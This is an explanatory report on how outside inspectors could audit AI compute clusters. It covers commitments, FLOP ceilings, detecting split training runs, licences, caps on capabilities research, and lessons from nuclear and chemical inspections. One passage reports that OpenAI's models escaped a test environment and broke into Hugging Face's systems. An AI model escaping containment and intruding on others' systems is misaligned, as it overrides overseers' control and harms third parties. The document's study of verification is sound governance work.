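# Inspecting and Auditing Large Compute Clusters to Verify That Only Permitted AI Experiments Run

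## What inspecting a compute cluster means and why it is proposed

Inspecting a compute cluster is a proposed way to check how an AI developer uses its computing hardware. An outside party examines the chips, the records of what they did, or both, and tries to establish whether the cluster ran only work permitted by a rule, licence or international agreement. The owner keeps its models, code and customer data secret throughout. Researchers have published designs for such inspections since 2023, but no full inspection regime is known to be operating.

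The wider field is called AI verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by a panel of independent scientists, uses the term to mean the ability to attest to claims about how someone else develops and uses AI, such as the size of a training run or the safety tests a developer applied. The brief lists four ways to get evidence about such claims: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware measurements, and whistleblower protections.

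### Clusters, workloads and FLOP

A compute cluster consists of many AI chips linked by fast networks so that they can work on one job. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters. The fast links matter because a large model does not fit into the memory of one chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how software usually splits the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) among the chips and updates all of them after every step. Gaming cards have slower links, so they are poorly suited to training at the largest scale.

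A workload is any job run on a cluster. In training, software adjusts a model's weights as the model processes vast amounts of data. In inference, a finished model processes new inputs, for instance to answer a user's question. One training run takes far more computing than one answer, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that inference accounts for most AI computing overall because there are so many answers.

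Experiments are the third main use. Developers test methods on smaller runs before committing to a large one, generate artificial training data, and do basic research. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The estimate covers one company in one year, but if the proportion is roughly typical, a rule that applied only to final training runs would miss most of the computing that goes into a new model. A sanctioned experiment is one that the applicable rule permits, and the inspector's task is to find out whether the cluster ran anything else.

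The size of a workload is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. Shavit calculates that one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, or 8.6 × 10^19 in a day without idle time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. That is about 3,600 chip-days, or ten H100s running for a year, though real runs need more because chips fall short of their peak speed. Later models are far larger. The news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 chips of an older type for 90 to 100 days. It also cites an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips.

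### Why inspectors would start from the hardware

AI development draws on data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone with access can copy a dataset or an algorithm onto a small disk, and the same goes for a finished model. Computing power comes from physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make it easier to govern:

- It is detectable, because large-scale work requires thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of electricity.
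- It is excludable, because a supplier or government can keep a chip out of someone's hands.
- It is quantifiable, in chips, in operations per second and in total FLOP.
- Its supply is concentrated in a few companies.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The developer using a cluster is often not its owner, so an inspector may need records from both. Google, for example, divides its chips between its own AI laboratory, other internal uses and outside cloud customers, according to Epoch AI.

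None of this shows an inspector what the chips were doing. According to Shavit's paper, training a beneficial model and training one for criminal use require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. An inspector who counts the servers learns how much work the cluster could do, but little about what it actually did. To find that out, the inspector needs records and some reason to trust them.

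Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that rules would ideally prohibit dangerous AI directly, but that this is not feasible while the dangers are so poorly understood. It instead focuses on checking that chips are not being used for large training runs. This check becomes less effective as better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer FLOP, and it misses small models trained for a harmful purpose.

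### Prover and verifier

The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover, which may be a company or a government, owns or runs the cluster and claims to have followed the rule. The verifier, which may be an auditor, a regulator, another state or an international body, wants evidence for that claim.

The prover first declares which clusters it has and what it ran on them. Chips and workloads in this report are declared compute, and everything else is undeclared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the verifier's job between declared and undeclared compute.

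One half of verification is to show that the declared workloads were permitted. A prover can fail by lying, such as by reporting that the cluster trained a chemistry model when it trained a hacking model. It can also fail with a truthful declaration, such as by listing a dataset that contains forbidden biological sequences and hoping that nobody looks closely. So the verifier has to check both that the description is accurate and that the rule permits the work described.

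The other half is to show that there were no undeclared workloads. These could run on a declared cluster, during hours that the log lists as idle or spent on something harmless, or on a cluster that the prover never mentioned. This half is harder because the verifier has to show that something did not happen. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines verification through special security hardware, says that nearly complete records from one data centre can support the claim that no significant forbidden work took place there, but cannot show what happened in data centres without the equipment.

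If both halves hold, all large-scale work was permitted. Baker and colleagues point out that a prover who wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so the whole regime is roughly as strong as that check. Excellent analysis of declared training runs is of little use if nobody can find a hidden cluster. Narrower claims require less verification, so a company that only wants to show that it trained a certain model in a certain way does not need a search for hidden clusters.

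### Commitments

The verifier often wants records from months ago, but the prover would rather not hand over its records every day. A commitment, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint (or hash) of a record, meets both needs because it makes later changes to the record detectable without revealing its contents.

Suppose a prover's log for 3 March reads "Cluster B, 4,096 chips, 9 hours, training run 17". The prover feeds this line and a long random number into a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. It sends only this string to the verifier, who records the date. In April the verifier asks to see the entry. The prover hands over the line and the random number, and the verifier applies the same function and checks whether the result matches the string it received in March. If the prover had changed "9 hours" to "2 hours", the new string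 would look nothing like the old one, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a different log that gives the same string. The random number stops the verifier from guessing likely entries in March and testing each guess against the string.

A commitment proves that the record has not changed since March, but the record could already have been false then, since a false log gets an equally valid fingerprint. The designs therefore try to take the fingerprint from something the prover cannot easily falsify. Shavit would take it from the chip's memory, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, from the data passing through the cables between a data centre and the outside world.

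The verifier can open a random sample of the commitments instead of all of them. If a fraction *q* of the records is false, the chance that *k* randomly chosen records include at least one false one is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a prover who misreports one record in a thousand. In that case, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record, whether the archive holds a million records or a billion. This calculation assumes that the verifier can recognise a false record on seeing it, which is a separate and harder problem.

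### Three levels of trust

How much evidence is enough depends on who is asking and how far the prover might go to mislead them.

A company that hires an auditor usually wants to be believed. It may want to show customers or the public how it used its chips, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that a cloud provider might want to show that nobody used its chips for an unreported large training run. The auditor can read internal records and question staff. The main worries are mistakes, gaps and records that make the company look better than it should. Such an audit still depends on access and some good faith, and a company trying to deceive its auditor would control most of the material the auditor sees.

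A regulator must inspect companies that never wanted the inspection, but unlike an auditor, it can order them to keep records and punish them for false ones. Shavit models the prover, the company being inspected, as a covert adversary that will break the rule only if it expects to appear compliant. A good chance of detection deters such a company, and signed reports from the chips might restrain most companies. Refusal to cooperate is itself a warning sign, as it is in a financial audit.

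Most of these supports are missing between rival states. A government can direct several of its companies to share a forbidden run, and it controls the buildings where the evidence is produced. It can also have a skilled intelligence service tamper with the chips, and hardware specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's built-in protections. No court has authority over both states. The inspected state will also fear that the inspectors have come to steal models or find military targets. Equipment that satisfies a regulator may therefore be useless here. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives the example of confidential computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed test on secret inputs and see only the result. The Board says in its brief that this feature can already support some forms of verification but is unlikely to withstand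 every state-level attack.

Experts disagree about whether this last level can be reached. The same brief reports estimates for verification through hardware that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that with a serious effort, states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years, using purpose-built monitoring devices and a data centre that both sides have checked. Baker and colleagues also see plausible solutions to every obstacle they identified, but expect that a determined state could get around the technical measures until much more research is done.

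### From Shavit's proposal to "Pacing the Frontier"

Much of this work follows the approach in Shavit's March 2023 paper. The paper proposed that chips carry firmware (built-in control software) that copies the model weights in memory at random moments and keeps a hash of each copy. The developer would store a transcript of every training run, including its data and settings. When inspectors found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to the hashed weights, and the two sides would check it together without exposing the contents. Governments would track chips from the factory to prevent anyone from secretly stockpiling them.

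Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, with the sample size calculated in the same way as for commitments. Shavit calculates that for an owner of 100,000 H100s, about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run on the scale of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. Detecting runs of that size worldwide, across ten million faster chips, would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the size limit. It also depends on firmware and transcript checks that did not exist, and Shavit presented the scheme as a list of problems to solve rather than a finished system. The scheme would not cover chips already sold without the necessary security features.

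Later designs cover more workloads and depend less on any single safeguard. Baker and colleagues include large-scale inference as well as training, and combine chip features with external sensors, network taps, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Cankaya and colleagues propose a design that doesn't require a processor both sides trust. Concern about abuse has also grown. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* warns that some versions of these mechanisms could allow far-reaching control over who can run which computations.

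In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers published a statement entitled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, reprinted in full by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated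 AI development".

The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. The Decoder observes that its signatories disagree among themselves. They made up only about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to a count that thezvi quotes. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, complained that the wording played down the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

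The letter does not mention chips or inspections either. It is relevant because it explains that nobody slows down alone, since each company and each country is under pressure not to fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had led the company to pause its own model training. A competitor asked to match such a pause would want to know that the chips had really stopped and were not doing the same work under another name. Rodriguez, in a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls a cap on the computing power behind any one model the most obvious form of speed limit for AI. Such a cap would also need inspections, because it would bind only those companies whose computing someone else could check.

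## Writing a rule that inspectors can check

To confirm that a cluster ran only permitted experiments, an inspector needs a rule that defines them. The rule's wording largely determines how much the inspector has to see. An inspector can check "no training run above 10^26 FLOP" by counting operations, but has to judge the purpose of the work to check "no research that makes AI more capable". In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect that an agreement might limit the size of training runs, require a licence for them, or restrict the data and algorithms they use.

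Five kinds of rule recur in the proposals, and each needs different evidence:

| Rule | What the verifier has to establish | Where the evidence is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP ceiling on a training run | The operations in each run, and which jobs belong to the same run | Runs split into several jobs |
| Licence before a run | That the run matched its application, and that nobody trained without a licence | Changes after approval, unlicensed runs |
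| List of approved models | Which model each chip was running | Modified copies, and what the model was used for |
| Cap on the share of compute spent on capabilities research | The company's total computing and the purpose of each job | Labels on research jobs, chips missing from the total |
| Ban on certain uses | What the work was for | Intent, which leaves little trace on a chip |

### FLOP ceilings

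A FLOP ceiling is the easiest of these rules to state, and the size of a run is also fairly easy to estimate. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that training a language model takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights therefore reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 2.4 trillion tokens. A verifier can compare this figure with a second estimate based on the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. If the two disagree, the developer needs to explain the difference.

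The compute thresholds in existing law trigger duties rather than bans. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency by large AI developers, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting requirement at the same figure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

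*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much lower limits for a different purpose. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24, but not for smaller ones. By the paper's figures, the 10^24 limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24).

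The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which is any further training of a finished model, such as fine-tuning it for a task. This limit also covers all further training of models that existed before the treaty. Chips perform more operations per second when they store numbers less precisely, so the draft counts either the raw operations or their equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher.

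To make these limits enforceable, the draft bans clusters of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is slow enough to discourage most secret training. But they would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, so restricting cluster size is much less effective at enforcing that limit.

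### What a FLOP ceiling misses

A fixed ceiling on training compute restricts less as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computing by a factor of about seven on its own. Pilz, Heim and Brown find in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that such gains let more developers reach a given level of performance over time. Regulators can lower the ceiling to keep up, but then they have to watch more clusters, including smaller ones.

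Much of this progress comes from experiments far below any proposed ceiling, so a limit on single runs would do little to slow it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns of a "software overhang" if a rule delays large runs but not research. Developers would accumulate better methods without using them at full scale, and capabilities could jump when someone approved a large run. Other countries could also steal the methods in the meantime.

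Developers can also build on existing models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that when the EU drafted its AI Act, the initial training run, or pre-training, accounted for 90 to 99 percent of the computing used to train a model. Developers now rely heavily on later stages and on distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one, so the size of the pre-training run is a weaker guide to what the finished model can do. Scher and colleagues' separate limit on post-training addresses part of this problem, but it requires inspectors to look for runs a tenth the size.

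A third gap is heavy computing at run time. The 2025 paper *Beyond Compute* describes repeated sampling, in which a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem. This can improve the results without adding to the model's training compute total. The paper also points to biology tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and uses far less computing than an advanced language model. Scher and colleagues accept that their limits on training would not be enough once someone had trained a model that was dangerous to run. They say governments would then have to control inference too, which they expect to be more invasive.

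### Splitting a run to stay below the line

Any threshold gives developers a reason to make their work look smaller. Compute structuring means splitting or altering a workload so that it appears to stay below the threshold. The term comes from finance, where people break up a large payment to avoid a bank's reporting limit. Seferis and Fist describe three forms. A developer can divide a run into a series of shorter jobs, spread it across several accounts or cloud companies at the same time, or disguise it as another kind of work, such as a weather simulation.

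A cloud provider that compared each job separately with the legal threshold would miss a run split in this way. Seferis and Fist therefore want providers to look at jobs together and to share records of large jobs with each other or a regulator, using identifiers instead of names. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run, and that these providers know who their customers are. Providers already collect most of the necessary measurements for billing and maintenance, and would not need to see the customer's code or data.

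In the first of the method's two steps, the provider compares each job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between its servers. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a total-operations threshold of 10^24 at this step, because a job below the legal threshold might be part of a larger run.

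The second step adds up a customer's suspicious jobs, combining those that follow one another and those that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the combined work exceeds the legal line or a limit on operations per second, the provider flags the customer for inspection. The limit on speed is meant to stretch a hidden run to at least three years, whereas a frontier run usually takes about 100 days. A forbidden run matters less if its model is outdated by the time it finishes.

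A run that reaches a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP in three years needs about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 1,000 H100s at peak speed. Few customers rent that many. Under Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the number falls to about ten H100s, and providers would have to examine a great many ordinary businesses. A lower ceiling therefore causes more false alarms as well as forbidding more runs.

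Seferis and Fist conclude that their method would catch all three forms of structuring. They reason that splitting a run does not reduce its total computing, and that disguising a run can add activity but cannot remove the operations that training needs. They did not test the method on real or simulated workloads, so nobody knows how often it would miss a run or flag an innocent customer.

Seferis and Fist identify one exception, which is training whose parts hardly communicate. Researchers have already cut communication between sites by a factor of about 500, but only for models of up to a billion weights on four servers with eight H100s each. Seferis and Fist expect that traffic from a frontier run would remain visible even after such a reduction. If the parts could train almost independently, the second step would have no data exchange to detect.

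The method also relies on honest providers. A company that trains on its own chips would be measuring its own jobs, and in an agreement between rival states, the provider may answer to the government under inspection. The method's second step examines one customer's jobs at a time, so identity checks have to reveal when several customers are the same developer.

### Licences and lists of approved models

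Under a licensing rule, inspectors examine a run before it starts. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would give officials supervised access to all its training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and the developer could later make only small changes agreed in advance. The officials could request copies of the model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

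This is far more intrusive than counting operations but reveals much more about the run. The verifier still needs evidence that the cluster ran the approved code and that nobody trained without a licence. Lifland argues that almost any such rule requires a full account of a company's chips, because a developer could apply for a licence for one run and carry out another on unmonitored hardware.

A licence can also apply to access to chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a rule of this kind that the US government issued on 16 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. To check compliance, officials have to know who the customers are and how much they rent, but not what they compute. This makes the rule easier to check, but it also means that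 the rule treats harmless and dangerous workloads alike.

A list of approved models would restrict a cluster to running certain finished models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simple version as the first of four options for the United States. The government would temporarily pause improvements to the most capable models, which it could enforce by making companies use all their computing for inference. Inspectors would not have to judge the purpose of a training run, since any training would break the rule.

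A verifier could compare a hash of the model on the chips with a hash of the approved model. Even a minor update changes the hash, so the rule has to specify whether modified copies need new approval. A matching hash doesn't show how people use the model, and an approved model can write code for AI research or generate training data for its successor. Lifland raises this problem for a related rule, under which a company must wait before using a new model internally. An auditor would have to separate internal from external use and make sure that research done by the public version did not return to the company.

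A delay that applied only to public release would need hardly any inspection, because everyone can see when a model comes out. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that developers could continue to build more capable models in the meantime. The delay could therefore fail to slow the activity that worries its supporters.

### Capping the share spent on capabilities research

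Some recent proposals limit research as a whole. Lifland gives the example of a rule that lets a company use no more than 10 percent of its computing for AI research and development. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a 15 percent cap on capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more capable, starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI.

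In their example of a disclosure, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing and raises the share for serving customers from 19 to 51 percent. The figures are invented, but they show the intended effect. The chips keep running, and most of them do work other than capabilities research.

A cap of this kind covers small experiments, fine-tuning, and inference that helps with research. A company can't get around it by splitting a run, since every piece counts towards the same total. But the verifier needs to know how much computing the company has in total, because the company could appear to comply by leaving research chips out of the records. The verifier also has to compare different types of chip and allow for idle ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's own account of how it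 divides its computing, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures.

### Separating capabilities research from safety research

The cap depends on separating capabilities work from other computing, which researchers find hard to do. Larsen and Dean count computing as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot make large capabilities gains with its supposedly harmless computing.

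Some of the hard cases follow from the way companies work:

- A customer's conversation with a model is ordinary service until the company trains on it. Larsen and Dean give such traffic its own entry in their sample disclosure.
- Internal tests can reveal dangerous behaviour, but they also show researchers which experimental model performs best.
- A project that teaches a model to notice its own mistakes may make it both safer and better at long tasks. Under Larsen and Dean's definition, the whole project would count as capabilities work.
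- Software that watches a company's own research agents makes them safer to use, and may let the company use more of them.

The last case could use a lot of computing. Anthropic devotes 6 to 12 percent of its computing to safety monitoring, depending on the task, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. The upper figure is not far below the proposed 15 percent cap.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three tests for a definition. First, restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. Second, this should remain true when companies reframe their work to avoid the label. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. The simplest definition that passes counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield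 reject it because they want companies to use their remaining computing to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information more widely.

They therefore exempt some narrow safety work and product development, and would rather label too much as capabilities work than too little. Activities that use very little computing can go in either category. They suggest dropping one or both exemptions if these prove too hard to judge. That would make inspection simpler, but it would also put some genuine safety research under the cap and give companies less reason to do it.

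A cap on capabilities research gives companies a strong incentive to relabel it. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, research without significant effects on capabilities grows from 4 to 11 percent of the total after the reallocation. If half of that 11 percent were really capabilities work, the true capabilities share would be about 25 percent instead of the reported 19. Auditors can examine samples of the projects in detail, but this only helps if they can agree on how to classify them.

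In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour a narrower target. They would first define the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Past that point, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. The authors are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they want to leave most development alone. This would restrict fewer projects than a general cap, but someone would have to separate capabilities research from safety research and also decide which capabilities research is the riskiest.

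### Bans on certain uses

A ban on a use or goal directly addresses the feared outcome, but it gives inspectors the least to measure. Under a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, developers who break a proposed ban on artificial superintelligence could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Scripps News. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence in their draft as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not find that ability recorded in a log, and nobody could safely test for it.

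Under the draft, if a developer trains a model beyond the limits without authorisation, the coalition presumes that the developer is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then have to prove only the size of the run and the lack of permission, not the developer's intent.

The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. Much of that work could take place on small clusters, so Scher and colleagues rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find it. They consider this practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The list of approved techniques also helps inspectors find some physical evidence. If they see an unfamiliar method in the code for a medium-sized run, somebody has probably done the forbidden research already.

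## Learning from nuclear, chemical and biological inspections

Inspectors can apply a rule only if the inspected party gives them access to the relevant buildings, equipment and records. Governments have negotiated this kind of access since the early nuclear age, and designs for compute inspection draw heavily on the results. Wasil and colleagues pair each of their ten verification methods with a precedent from another field. They caution that nobody yet knows how well some of the methods based on special chips would work in practice.

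### Accounting for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It applied these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

The basic method is bookkeeping. A plant's operator records all the uranium or plutonium that enters and leaves each part of the plant, and at intervals measures what is there. Inspectors then check the records and take measurements of their own. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA calls any difference "material unaccounted for" (MUF) and calculates it as

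MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE,

where PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the stock at the end. If a store began with 100 kg, received 40 kg and shipped 30 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If the operator finds only 108 kg, then 2 kg is unaccounted for.

For items that inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies, the difference between the records and the count should be zero, and someone has to explain any discrepancy. Powders and liquids are harder to account for, because measurements are imprecise and some material stays behind in pipes and filters. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.2 percent at an enrichment plant and 1 percent at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. If the plutonium plant handled 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakings, the uncertainty would be 8 kg.

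The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity before a state could turn it into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal but 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium, so inspectors can check low-enriched uranium less often.

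Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading these figures as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore considers the agency chronically underfunded already. The threshold therefore depends partly on how much inspection the member states will pay for.

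A compute inspector could use both kinds of accounting. Chips are items, so a count of them should balance exactly. FLOP are more like plutonium in solution, because the inspector has to estimate the total from chip speeds and running times. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A 1 percent error in that total would be 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about thirty times the limit on a training run in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Accounting could therefore reveal the diversion of a large part of a big cluster, but verifying compliance with a low limit would also require evidence about individual jobs.

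The IAEA still uses the 25 kg significant quantity from its first glossary, published in 1980, but better training methods could make a FLOP ceiling obsolete within a few years. The inspecting body would need the authority to revise the ceiling without renegotiating the whole agreement.

### Seals, cameras and building plans

Inspectors cannot measure everything again on every visit. Once they have checked a container, they attach a seal that shows whether someone has opened it, though it does not keep anyone out. Some seals are simple numbered devices on a metal wire. Others send light through a loop of optical fibre, and a battery-powered circuit logs each opening. Cameras record the area while the inspectors are away. As long as the seals and recordings are intact, inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement. A broken seal does not prove that anything is missing, so inspectors measure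 the material again.

Seals and cameras could keep a count of chips accurate in the same way. They would reveal little about what the chips are running, since the owner can load a different program onto a sealed rack without touching the seal.

Inspectors also check the building itself. Under its safeguards agreement, a state has to tell the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Inspectors compare the finished building with the plans and can return until they have confirmed that it is no longer usable. This process, called design information verification, would also work well for data centres. Owners could register a large cluster at the planning stage, and inspectors could examine its power supply and cables before anyone loaded a secret model. A site designed for inspection would also be cheaper to monitor than one that needed new equipment later.

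At some nuclear fuel factories, the operator reports its activities to an electronic mailbox in almost real time. Inspectors arrive at random and at short notice, and compare the plant with the reports. The operator has to file each report before it knows whether anyone will check it, so it cannot report honestly only when it expects an inspection. This routine resembles the commitments described earlier, and a cluster's owner could file its job log in the same way.

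The closest nuclear counterpart to an AI cluster is probably a centrifuge plant. It can enrich uranium for power stations or, with changes to how the centrifuges operate, for weapons. The centrifuge design is also secret, partly because another state could copy it. At plants declared to enrich uranium to 5 percent or less, the IAEA uses "limited frequency unannounced access". Inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to look around, take radiation readings and samples, and check seals, but the arrangement restricts their visits and activities to protect the technology. This shows that inspectors can check secret dual-use machines without learning how to build them.

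### What Iraq changed

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and part of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. These visits covered the material Iraq had declared and the agreed points for measuring it.

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform intended to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, which states can sign in addition to their existing agreement. States that sign report on parts of their nuclear industry that the older agreements barely cover or leave out, including uranium mines and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places and wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths. Laboratories then examine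 particles from the cloths, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which can reveal what people have handled in a room.

The IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use only if the state has both agreements. Even then, the conclusion means only that inspectors evaluated all their information and found no sign of diversion or secret work. This judgement rests on many partial checks, and compute inspectors could hardly give a stronger assurance that no hidden clusters exist.

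A compute agreement limited to declared clusters would have the same weakness that Iraq exploited. Negotiators could avoid this by drafting the agreement from the start to cover chip factories and sales records and to give inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites.

The United States and China, the states that matter most for an AI agreement, have never accepted these safeguards in full. Like the other three recognised nuclear-weapon states, they make voluntary offers, in which each state gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities and the agency selects some to inspect. For 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA concluded only that material in the selected facilities had remained in peaceful use or that the states had withdrawn it as their agreements allowed. If the two rivals wanted to check all of each other's computing, they would therefore be going well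 beyond their own nuclear practice.

### Chemical weapons: inspections on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers an industry in which many factories handle chemicals with both civilian and military uses. In routine inspections, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compare declared sites with the state's yearly declarations. Most declared industrial sites are eligible for these inspections, according to guidance from DESNZ, the UK department responsible for energy and for the convention. A routine inspection does not imply that anyone suspects the factory.

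A challenge inspection implies suspicion. Any OPCW member state can demand one at any declared or undeclared site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

The treaty's verification annex reserves challenge inspections for specially designated inspectors, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The inspectors first confirm the site's location and perimeter, then secure the site and monitor its exits so that nobody can remove evidence while the two sides discuss access. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours unless the state agrees to an extension.

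The convention reconciles this right with the host's secrets through managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present, which keeps the rest of a recipe secret. If there are many sensitive buildings, it can let inspectors choose a few at random to inspect. But a host that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way.

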